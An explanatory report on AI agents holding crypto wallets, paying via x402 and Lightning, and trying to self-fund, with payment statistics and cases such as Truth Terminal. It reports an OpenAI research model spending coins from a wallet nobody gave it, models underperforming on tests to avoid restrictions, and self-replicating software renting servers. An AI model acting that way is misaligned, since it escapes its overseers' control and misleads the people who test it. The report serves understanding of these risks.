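# AI agents acquiring money, compute and cloud infrastructure on their own

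## What it means for an AI agent to acquire resources on its own

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Developers have built agents for programming, research and customer service. Some agents also hold cryptocurrency, pay for online services, rent servers and sell work to strangers. AI risk researchers call this resource acquisition. They are most concerned about agents acquiring money and compute, meaning the processors that run language models and other software.

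It is usually easy to confirm that a payment happened, but much harder to confirm that an agent made it "on its own". Many of the cases are reported by companies that sell wallets, hosting or agents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open problems in AI safety, finds that the agent ecosystem generally lacks transparency. One announcement uses "without human intervention" to mean that nobody clicked to confirm a purchase, while in another the phrase should mean that no person supplied the money, the accounts or the instructions. These meanings need separate terms.

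### Models, scaffolds and what they cost to run

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a web page or send a payment by itself. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, consists of the loop, the memory, the tools and the credentials (passwords and keys). The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes the combination of model and scaffold: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

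In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a description of the tools. The model responds with a request, such as to pay three dollars to a certain address. The scaffold carries out the request if its rules allow, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model for the next step. Whoever wrote the scaffold decided whether to limit spending or require human confirmation, so the same model can be unable to spend any money in one scaffold and able to empty an account in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, draws a distinction similar to that between model and scaffold when it separates GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the product that OpenAI built around several models.

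Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model. Providers usually charge per token, which is a word or part of one. The model keeps nothing between steps. *How coding agents work*, a set of notes on Willison's guide to the subject, explains that the scaffold therefore resends the whole history each time, so the bill grows faster than the history does. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth, for a total of about five million. Providers reduce the bill by charging less for repeated text.

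*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of about one dollar an hour for running M2.5, a model from the developer MiniMax. This is the seller's own figure and holds only under certain configurations; other agent set-ups use far more tokens. At that rate, an agent that runs nonstop costs about $720 a month in inference alone. Customers often buy API credits, a prepaid balance that programs draw down as they use the service through its API (application programming interface), the connection it provides for other software.

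The scaffold needs very little computing power, so it can run on a virtual private server (VPS), a rented share of a computer in a data centre. A large model cannot run there because it needs specialised processors. A typical agent therefore depends on at least two suppliers, one hosting the scaffold and one running the model, and either can cut it off. Provisioning means ordering, configuring and starting computing resources.

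### Keys, coins and identity checks

A private key is a long secret number that software uses to sign cryptocurrency transactions. The network accepts a transaction with a valid signature no matter who or what produced it. A wallet is the software that stores the key. The prices of Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies vary, which makes budgeting difficult, so agents tend to pay in stablecoins, which are meant to keep a fixed value. One unit of USDC, for example, is meant to be worth one US dollar.

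Whoever holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues contrast this with a bank account, which a bank ties to a verified person. Cryptocurrency appears in so many reports about agents because agents have no identity documents. Banks, exchanges and some cloud providers require an identity check, called KYC ("know your customer"). Even services without a formal check have sign-up steps that hinder agents. According to *AI终于能自己花钱了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, an agent that needs a paid API normally finds the sign-up page and then asks a human to fill in the details, attach a credit card, solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) and obtain the API key. Some newer arrangements, such as the x402 protocol for paying within an ordinary web request, remove most of those steps.

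An agent that can pay may still have to prove its identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete, though the test results it shows come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers have long since replaced. Sellers can also refuse agents that are able to pay. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that could pay them in stablecoins. The unresolved issue there is how a website can tell whom an agent is working for.

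### Five activities that reports run together

An agent holds money if its scaffold can sign with a private key or draw on a balance, regardless of where the money came from.

Spending means that the agent picks a purchase, within whatever limits someone has set, and the money leaves. Renting compute is a kind of spending, but it deserves its own name because it turns money into running time. The most literal example is EternalSeedBox, the software in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), which copies itself onto VPS instances that it pays for in real Bitcoin through a third-party marketplace. (The paper claims a first for this. In Tierra, an older experiment, self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time inside a virtual environment, and no real money changed hands.)

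An agent earns money when outsiders pay for something it supplies. This excludes top-ups from its sponsor, the person or company that provides its first money, accounts, keys or instructions. An agent can earn without having a wallet, since the customer's payment may go straight to the sponsor's bank.

Self-funding, or covering one's own costs, is the most demanding of the five. The agent must earn at least as much from outsiders as it costs to run, over a stated period. Qu and colleagues count inference, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts among the costs. An agent that takes in $200 in a week has earned money, but if it runs nonstop and inference costs a dollar an hour, inference alone comes to $168, and the other costs may well use up the remaining $32.

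An event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 shows how easily holding, spending and earning money can be confused. *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that agents there bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services in USDC, without human approval of each purchase. An executive of XDC Network, the blockchain company that hosted the event, said that paying had been the one thing agents still could not do and that the event had closed the gap. The event demonstrated holding and spending. The payments between agents resemble earning, but every agent started with a wallet loaded with USDC credits, and XDC Network covered the transaction fees. Passing that money among themselves could not make the agents self-funding as a group.

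### Five questions to ask of any case

A person usually sets the goal, but several steps may separate that person from the agent that pursues it. Willison deliberately left "set by a user" out of his definition because in some systems one model sets the goal for another. The instruction may also be as loose as "make money", which leaves the agent to decide everything else.

A developer usually supplies the first money by giving the agent a budget, which the agent spends on computing power, data or the services of other models, as the German finance site wallstreet-online describes in *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. Even if the agent chooses what to buy, all the money it spends is the developer's.

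It matters who opened the accounts, because that person has typically passed the identity checks and accepted the terms of service. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems do not recognise software as an actor and generally hold developers, deployers or operators liable.

Saying that an agent "has a wallet" can describe very different arrangements, depending on who holds the keys. In August 2026, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, announced a two-layer design in which a human controls an account wallet and the agent gets a virtual wallet with a fixed amount in it. 爱范儿 compares this to pocket money, since an owner who would never give an agent a card with a $10,000 limit may be happy to let it spend ten dollars. By contrast, if an agent's scaffold holds the only copy of a key, no one else can move or withhold the funds.

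An agent's sponsor may be able to stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. If the sponsor can't, the hosting company or the model provider may be able to. Having money does little to protect the agent from either company, since it still halts if the host switches off the only server it runs on.

In a hypothetical purchase, an agent pays 12 USDC for a month of VPS hosting. The network records the same amount and recipient for both cases in the columns below.

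| Question | Delegated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A shopkeeper, who asked the agent to move her price tracker to a new server | A developer, who typed "keep running and make money" a year ago and has since lost interest |
| Who supplied the first money? | The shopkeeper, who put in 50 USDC that morning | The developer put in 20 USDC, long since spent; strangers who bought translations paid for this server |
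| Who opened the accounts? | The shopkeeper, in her own name | The agent, at a host that asks only for payment |
| Who holds the keys? | A wallet service that obeys the shopkeeper | The agent's scaffold, which holds the only copy |
| Who can stop the agent? | The shopkeeper, at any moment | Each host can close its own server, but a copy runs elsewhere |

Most real cases fall between the columns, and changing one answer can matter a great deal. If the developer in the right-hand column had kept a copy of the key, he could empty the wallet at any time, and an agent that looked independent would keep running only as long as he allowed it. The goal and the accounts matter most for deciding who is responsible, while control depends mainly on the keys and the off switch. Qu and colleagues describe most of today's agents as "delegated programs". They reserve "self-sovereign agent" for a system that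 can sustain itself without a human sponsor, and as of April 2026 they believed no fully developed one existed.

### Capability and propensity

Two further terms, capability and propensity, describe the model more than the arrangements around it. A capability is what a model can do when told to, and a propensity is what it tends to do without being told. To measure capability, a tester might instruct a model to rent a server, supply a payment card and count the successes. To measure propensity, the tester would set some other task, leave the means of acquiring money or servers within reach, and watch whether the model uses them. An incident from June 2026 concerns propensity. An OpenAI research model assigned a programming job spent valueless test coins from a wallet that nobody had given it, as the Ukrainian outlet PSM reports in *ШІ OpenAI самостійно отримав доступ до криптогаманця та витратив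 кошти*.

Test results on a model's capabilities are a poor guide to its propensities, and vice versa. A model that rents a server perfectly when instructed may never do so unasked. A low capability score is also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Research on propensities remains sparse, which is partly why Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) concentrate on capabilities in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They concede that the two are sometimes hard to separate.

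An agent also needs the opportunity to acquire resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the deployment environment as a separate factor, which includes an agent's permissions to make payments or open accounts. A model with both the skill and the inclination to acquire resources will acquire nothing if its scaffold has no payment tool and no way to reach one.

### Why money and compute draw attention

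The theoretical worry starts from the fact that money and compute are useful to a system for almost any goal, because it needs both to run. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. The system could do its job better if it had backup suppliers and its own processors and wasn't interrupted at busy times, and none of this requires anything like a human desire for power.

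The argument is weaker for small tasks. An agent booking one flight on a fixed budget gains nothing from a second server, and agents of the sort Willison describes stop when they are done. The argument applies much better to open-ended goals such as "make money", which people already give to agents. It describes what would be useful to a capable planner, but experiments have to test whether current models act that way.

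The question is pressing for people who study loss of control because an agent currently stops when its sponsor stops paying. An agent that could earn money and rent compute for itself would no longer depend on a sponsor. Grey and Segerie accordingly list making money and acquiring compute among the components of autonomous replication, alongside installing and maintaining copies and adapting to obstacles. Testing of these two abilities is incomplete. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, leaves out the purchase of compute because financial access is complicated to simulate, but acknowledges that many of the riskier ways of persisting depend on it. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication that met their criteria. They graded the evidence "speculative" because the studies pointed in opposite directions, and it covers only systems available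 up to mid-2025.

Agents compete with people for resources. A processor that serves an agent for an hour can't serve another customer in that time, and an agent that earns money online bids for work that freelancers also want. Qu and colleagues expect the pressure on wages to be strongest in entry-level and mid-level remote programming. When an agent sells honest work, the customer gets something for the money, but the owner of funds or server time taken without permission gets nothing. The sums are still small. At an event in Abu Dhabi with over 200 participants, agents turned over a little more than $1,000 in a day. But software is easy to copy, and a single agent that dependably earned more than it cost would give its operator a reason to run many copies.

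## Holding money: agents with cryptocurrency wallets

Signing with a private key and drawing on a balance both count as holding money, but key possession, spending authority and legal ownership are separate and can belong to different parties. Whoever possesses the key stores a copy of it and can produce a valid signature. Whoever has spending authority can send a payment without anyone else's approval. The legal owner is the party a court would recognize as owning the money. Ordinary businesses also split control of money between parties. A purchasing clerk may spend up to $500 on a company card without asking, though the money belongs to the company and the bank can decline the charge.

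*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, classifies agents by how much they may do alone. Semi-autonomous agents transact within set permissions, while fully autonomous agents manage their own funds and sign without human approval. The fully autonomous category combines control of the key with the ability to pay without human approval, which current products separate. An agent with a Coinbase wallet, for example, can pay without human approval but has no access to the key.

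*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, because an operator can still shut the agent down. Companies that build wallets and payment protocols often claim that it does. A more defensible claim, according to the survey, is that blockchain payment systems are harder to interfere with than centralised ones, which would benefit human users just as much.

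### Why a key suits software

Banks require an identity check, but software can set up a wallet without one. A program picks a very large random number as the private key, computes the matching public address, and can receive money there straight away.

Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) adds that cards and bank accounts suit agents poorly because agents need to pay instantly and transaction fees would consume the tiny sums involved. Lightning Labs has an interest in this argument, since it makes software for the Lightning Network, a system for fast, small Bitcoin payments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that agents can also use conventional finance through software, and already have. A program can operate an account once a person has opened it.

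A private key is still the better choice for anyone who wants the agent to be the only party in control. Engineers from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto groups Teleport and Flashbots found this when they built TEE_HEE, a bot meant to have sole control of an X account and an address on the Ethereum blockchain. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that for the wallet, the software only had to generate a key and never give it out. The X account took far more work because a person could get back into it in several ways. The software had to change the password of an email account that had no recovery option, change the X password, unlink any phone number and connected apps, and end every open session. The wallet needed no such steps because a private key has no reset procedure.

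Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. But Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze USDC held at a particular address.

### Where to keep the key

The main design choice for an agent's wallet is where to put the key.

| Where the key is | What the agent can spend | Who else can move the money |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own context | Everything | Anyone who finds the key in a log or kept a copy |
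| With a wallet service | Up to preset limits | The customer, through the service |
| On a separate signing machine | Whatever its credentials allow | The person who runs the machine |
| Sealed in secure hardware | Whatever the sealed program allows | Nobody, unless the program provides for it |

The simplest way to give an agent a wallet is to have it generate a key and keep the key in its context, the text that the scaffold sends to the model. The documentation for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase supports, calls this unsafe. The key can end up in logs or caches, or leak through the software that carries messages to and from the model. The risk recurs at every step because the scaffold resends the history, including the key, each time.

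Wallet services keep the key away from the agent. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched one such service, Agentic Wallets, in February 2026. According to the crypto outlet ForkLog, the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and never reach a prompt or a model. The user sets limits on spending and session length, and the agent needs no further permission within them. In Coinbase's example, an agent spots an opportunity at three in the morning and moves the funds while its owner sleeps. Lourdesamy's *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments* contrasts these wallets, which can be added to any agent, with AgentKit, an earlier Coinbase toolkit that developers used to build a wallet into an agent when they created it. According to Base, the user signs in by giving an email address and receiving a one-time code.

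Coinbase also screens transactions and blocks those it considers high-risk, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Launches AI Wallets That Trade Crypto Autonomously*. The agent can spend within the user's limits, but Coinbase has the key and can refuse a payment even within those limits. All of this is Coinbase's own account of its product.

Turnkey, another company, sells the same separation to developers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how it works. The agent's software drafts a transaction and requests a signature. The service checks that the request comes from an authorised program and that the transaction follows the developer's rules before it signs.

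A developer who doesn't want to depend on a company can run their own signing service. In the set-up that Lightning Labs recommends, one machine holds the private keys and never connects to the public network. A second machine runs the agent and handles payments, but must get every signature from the first. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine won't find the keys there but could presumably still request payments, so the developer also needs to restrict what the agent's credentials allow. Lightning Labs supplies preset roles that let a buying agent only pay and a selling agent only issue invoices. A simpler mode stores the keys on the agent's machine, which the company considers suitable for tests and small sums.

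The kind of limit also matters. Lightning Labs offers a limit on each request and a cap on total spending. If an agent with only a $1 per-request limit gets stuck in a loop and buys the same $1 data 1,000 times, every purchase is within the limit and the developer loses $1,000. A total cap of $20 would stop the agent after 20 purchases. Both limits apply regardless of whether a purchase is worthwhile, so the cap is best treated as the amount the developer is prepared to lose.

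### Keys that the developer cannot read

With a wallet service or a signing machine, some person or company can still take the money. A developer who has seen a key may promise to forget it, but Nous Research notes that nobody can verify the promise. This worries people who buy tokens associated with an agent, because the developer might sell the agent's holdings and disappear. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying agents on decentralised infrastructure, most of them developers or founders. One said that buyers trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped."

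Developers who want to give buyers that assurance use a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, including the operating system and the administrator's tools. In outline, the procedure is:

1. The developer publishes the agent's source code and loads the program into the enclave.
2. The program generates a private key there. The code contains no instruction to output it.
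3. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. An outsider builds the program from the published code, computes its fingerprint and compares the two.

The last two steps are called remote attestation, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) states that software alone cannot forge the resulting proof. If the fingerprints match, the outsider knows which program has the wallet's key. He still has to read the code to find out what the program will do with the key, and trust the chip's manufacturer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that "trustless" systems often just move trust to code, hardware or whoever governs the system. Updates are another weak point. One of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed described letting a single key holder, a group of key holders or a vote decide on changes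 to the program. Whoever has that power could presumably install a version that hands over the wallet's key.

TEE_HEE used such an enclave, but its builders acknowledged how much remained outside it. The language model ran elsewhere, and they relied on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models, to return the answers faithfully. After seven days the enclave released the X account's credentials to a human administrator. TEE_HEE may well have been the only party with its Ethereum key, but the builders could easily stop it by unplugging the one machine it ran on.

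A sealed key is a disadvantage if the agent makes bad decisions because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the hardware that keeps the developer from stealing the money also keeps him from intervening. He can build in an off switch, but then buyers have to trust him again. At least one developer they interviewed accepted this drawback. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce new agents, the server stops an agent after the market value of its token has fallen for two weeks. Another interviewee thought most agents would collapse anyway if someone cut off their data feeds or their access to a model.

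### Who owns an agent's money

*The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an economy of agents on blockchains, claims that today's agents "cannot own assets, enter binding agreements, or receive payments directly." Agents can in fact already receive payments, since a wallet accepts money no matter who runs it. But they cannot legally own assets because they have no legal personhood, as Hu and colleagues note.

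This causes little difficulty for a wallet at Coinbase, because the customer put the money in and presumably still owns it. A sealed agent that has received money from strangers is a harder case. Hu and colleagues consider who would be responsible for harm that such an agent caused: the developer, the operators of the machines, the holders of the associated tokens, or nobody. They regard the question as largely unresolved. One developer they interviewed believed his team was legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team controlled whether the agent ran, even though it had not launched the associated coin.

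The developer's share of the money depends on how he sets up the wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three options for an agent that makes copies of itself. If each copy has an independent wallet, it keeps all its revenue. If the copies share one wallet with the developer, he can collect the income and can also halt them by withdrawing the funds. Under the third option, each copy has a private wallet and sends the developer part of any balance above a threshold. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, which seems right, because developers need a reason to build these agents.

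### Truth Terminal, the "first AI millionaire"

Truth Terminal is the best-known agent with a fortune. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, AI researcher Andy Ayrey made the chatbot by fine-tuning an open Llama model through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, and gave it limited autonomy to post on X.

In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began exchanging messages with the bot Truth Terminal and offered it a grant. The Daily Dot reported that the bot replied with a list of what it could use, including $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) put the grant at $50,000.

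The bot had no wallet to receive Andreessen's money. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a Spanish-language column, recounts that the bot gave him a Bitcoin address it had made up. Money sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet, gave the bot access and corrected the post. The bot's first payment, according to the column, was $1,000 to Ayrey for the use of an image generator. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot was using the wallet, but found that whoever controlled it had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

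The millions came from tokens that strangers sent the bot. An anonymous developer created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted it, and people wanted to send the bot some. Ayrey created a second wallet for these gifts, on the Solana blockchain, and MDZ reports that he did not give the bot access to it. At the peak, when all GOAT tokens together were worth about $1 billion, the bot's holdings were worth $66 million. Other developers have kept sending the bot new tokens, hoping it will mention them. At some point one of these tokens overtook GOAT as the bot's largest holding, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*.

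Accounts of who controls the money conflict. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its own crypto wallet independently. Nous Research, whose engineers built TEE_HEE partly in response to bots like this one, writes that the creator also has the private key, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bot or the creator made a payment. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, privately and on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". MDZ names no source for its distinction between the two wallets, but the distinction fits the sale better than Hu and colleagues' description does.

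Truth Terminal seems to have had at most a shared key to the bitcoin wallet and no access to the Solana wallet. It doesn't legally own the contents of either. Hu and colleagues report that Ayrey considered a charitable trust whose trustees would hold the assets and guide the bot's development. He has since created a non-profit foundation, Truth Collective, to administer the assets. The label "AI millionaire" overstates the bot's position, since people gave it tokens that its creator looks after.

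### Money that agents have lost

The $66 million is also a paper value, the market price multiplied by the number of tokens. A quick sale of such a holding might not fetch that amount. One example is Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by an OpenAI employee, which 林田 describes in *AI取引ボットが約3800万円を誤送金、ミームコイン市場で波紋* for the crypto site Coinspeaker. Three days after its launch, the bot controlled a Solana wallet that included about 5% of the supply of its own token, LOBSTAR. The developer had programmed it to chat with people on X and give them small rewards. One user joked that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (Solana's currency) for treatment. The bot tried to send a small donation but instead sent its entire holding of more than 52 million LOBSTAR, apparently because of a software bug or a misplaced decimal point.

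The tokens were worth about $250,000 on paper, and nobody could reverse the transfer. The recipient sold most of them within minutes but got only around $40,000 because there were too few buyers. The price dropped, but the mistake then attracted so much attention that within a day trading in LOBSTAR had passed $36 million and the price had risen by 32%.

The bot's own software signed a valid transaction for the wrong amount. Nobody had stolen the key, so hiding it would not have helped. A limit on transfer size, enforced outside the scaffold, should have blocked the transaction. A bank might have been able to recall the payment, which is one benefit of the identified accounts that are so hard for agents to open.

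Strangers can also deliberately trick an agent into making mistakes. A developer told Hu and colleagues that people had fed false information to a Spore.fun agent until it treated someone else's token as its own. Spore.fun's agents run in enclaves, which protect the program and the key from tampering but don't check whether the information the model receives is true.

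## Spending money: how agents pay for services

An agent with a funded wallet still needs a way to find out a seller's price and pay it. On most websites, a person has to enter card details on a checkout page. The x402 protocol, which Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now oversees, replaces that page with a short exchange between two programs. It is named after 402, "Payment Required", one of the status codes that web servers use to report the outcome of a request, like 404, "Not Found". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers reserved the code in 1997 for a web on which people would routinely pay for content, but fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and websites turned to advertising.

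### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent is researching a company and wants a record from a data service that charges one cent.

1. The scaffold sends the service an ordinary web request for the record.
2. The server responds with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. If the price is within the agent's limits, the wallet software signs an authorisation to move one cent in USDC to the seller's address. The scaffold repeats the request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
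4. The server checks the signature and the amount. It can do this itself, but usually asks a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, and the cent moves from the agent's address to the seller's.
6. The server sends the record and a receipt.

Polygon, a blockchain network that runs its own facilitators, describes the payment process in its documentation page *How it works* as two round trips with no sign-up, API key or contract. The facilitator normally pays the blockchain's transaction fee and, according to Cloudflare, never holds the buyer's money.

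A seller who delivers straight after step 4 risks not being paid, because a valid signature is only a promise of payment. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, reviewed bug reports from agent and blockchain projects and found nine about payment. In one project, the server did the paid work after checking the signature but never collected the money. In another, the server refused a properly authorised payment. Developers usually fixed the first kind of bug by delaying delivery until the payment had gone through.

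Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, points out that nobody reviews a payment between the agent signing it and the facilitator broadcasting it. A person approves the spending earlier, by funding the wallet and setting its limits. The model may not be involved in the payment either. A developer can write a scaffold that automatically pays any bill under five cents, in which case the model picks the data source without seeing the price.

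### Lightning and cards

Lightning Labs has a similar protocol, L402, for Bitcoin payments over the Lightning Network. The server again responds with code 402, this time with an invoice and an access token that does not work yet. The invoice contains the hash of a secret number. The agent's software pays the invoice, and the network lets the seller collect the money only by revealing the secret to the payer. The software then repeats its request with the token and the secret. The server hashes the secret and delivers the service if the result matches the hash in the invoice. An L402 buyer has therefore already paid when it sends the second request, whereas an x402 buyer sends a signature that the seller still has to use to collect payment.

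TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), from a site that promotes Bitcoin, objects that x402 payments depend on two trusted parties: Circle, which issues USDC, and Coinbase, which controls the blockchain they use. The objection is fair, since Circle can freeze USDC. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its value is not fixed. Bitcoin payments made over Lightning are not individually recorded on a public blockchain, so outsiders cannot count them as they can x402 payments.

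Card-based tools involve the user more directly. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets a person buy something inside a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant finds the product, but the person confirms the order before the merchant charges the card. Google's AP2 lets merchants verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The user can approve a particular basket or sign an instruction beforehand, such as to buy a certain concert ticket if it costs less than $100. These tools are still unsettled. *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a July briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, mentions an OpenAI pilot that is no longer running.

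| Method | When a person approves | How the money moves |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | In advance, by funding a wallet and setting limits | The facilitator submits the agent's signed authorisation |
| L402 (Lightning) | In advance, in the same way | The agent's software pays an invoice and gets a secret as proof |
| ACP | At the purchase, in the conversation | The merchant charges the person's card |
| AP2 | At the purchase, or in advance by signed instruction | The merchant charges the payment method that the user authorised |

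Cards and stablecoins suit different purchases, mainly because of fees. Jin and colleagues cite Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $49 purchase, the fee is about $1.72, which most shops would accept. On a one-cent purchase, it would be 30 times the price. Cards also come with dispute procedures, though Visa concedes that these assume human speed and a single identifiable order. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that Circle expects consumers' agents to pay by card, and machines to pay one another in stablecoins. Visa predicts much the same split. Each company has a stake in its part of that market, but the difference in fees supports their prediction.

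### A $49 purchase

In March 2026 the artist Ryan Seslow asked an agent to buy a pack of graphics from his own website for 49 USDC. Seslow (2026) describes the purchase as having "No human in the checkout loop" in *My AI Agent Bought My Own Digital Product*, a post on a City University of New York website.

Seslow ran the purchase twice that day. The first time, the agent found the pack and created an order, and a person paid through a Stripe link. The second time, the agent read the catalogue, placed the order and requested a quote. Seslow explains later in the post that he then sent the 49 USDC by hand from his Coinbase account. The agent checked on the Base blockchain that the payment had reached the shop's wallet, and collected the download link.

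Seslow set the goal and named the product. He supplied the money, which went from his Coinbase account to his own shop's wallet. He had evidently set up the agent's account as well. The agent had no keys, and Seslow could have stopped the purchase by not sending the money.

The agent spent nothing. It ordered the product that Seslow had named and then watched for his payment. It never signed the authorisation in step 3, which is the core of an x402 payment. The shop did work, since it gave a program a catalogue it could read and a way to order without a checkout page. Seslow, who now offers to build such shops for other artists, calls the transaction "controlled" and says his next step is to give the agent a funded wallet.

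He also links to the transaction on the blockchain so that readers can verify it. The record shows that 49 USDC moved between two addresses, but not that a person pressed the button or that the buyer and seller were the same man. Counts of agent payments have the same weakness, and they cover millions of transactions whose owners have not publicly explained how they were made.

### How much money moves

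The best-known count comes from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company. Its *Geography of Crypto Report 2026* counts over 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025, according to BTC-ECHO. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* cautions that this is the number of payments, not of users or dollars. Over 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Buyers paid for data, financial analysis, code checks and answers from AI models.

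Several other analysts have added up the payments. In the most detailed study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
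| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | All x402 payments to April 2026, less identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 5.5 cents |

Each average is the total value divided by the number of payments. Visa's article gives the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", which is inconsistent with its own totals. A few large payments raise the averages well above the typical payment. TFTC, citing Chainalysis, reports that payments above one dollar make up 95% of the value on Base.

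The counts are also inconsistent. Ling and colleagues' count ends in June and Jin and colleagues' begins in July. Together they total about 148 million payments, more than Chainalysis is reported to have found on the same blockchain by September. Payments carry no x402 label on the blockchain, so analysts have to identify them from lists of known facilitators. Differences between those lists may be one reason for the discrepancy.

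Some published figures are much harder to believe. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July, without naming a source. That amount would be nearly half of all the money Hodge found on three blockchains since the protocol began, and almost 40 times what Jin and colleagues measured on Base around the same time.

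### Money that goes in circles

Ling and colleagues doubt that most of these payments were purchases. Since the facilitator pays the transaction fee, someone who controls both the buying and the selling wallet can make millions of payments to themselves at almost no cost. They might do this to raise a service's place in public rankings, which are ordered by number of payments, or to promote a crypto token, since the promoters of some tokens cite payment volume as evidence of growth.

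The usual methods for spotting fake trading work badly here. Investigators look for activity around the clock, identical amounts, and many wallets with one source of funds. But a genuine agent might buy the same one-cent record all night, using a wallet that its provider funds along with thousands of others. So Ling and colleagues focused on whether money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

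A service named lnpay shows how little money this takes. One wallet started with 10,000 USDC and gave 337 others 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the lnpay wallet, worth $415,765 in total, and 98.3% of that money went straight back to the wallet that had funded them. These payments made up almost a quarter of all x402 payments in the study, at a net cost of $6,917.

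The researchers sorted the payments into three groups. About 21% were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money provably never left a closed group of wallets. Three wallets paying themselves in November 2025 account for nearly all of these. Another 64%, including lnpay's, stayed within a group of linked wallets that at least some money left. The remaining 15% went to recipients with no detectable link to the payer.

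The fictitious payments account for 54% of the money, so at most $20.3 million could be genuine. Only $187,861 of that demonstrably went from an unlinked payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, because linked wallets can belong to a company that manages them for real customers, and a genuine seller may not appear in the catalogue. Ling and colleagues make no claim about what any operator intended.

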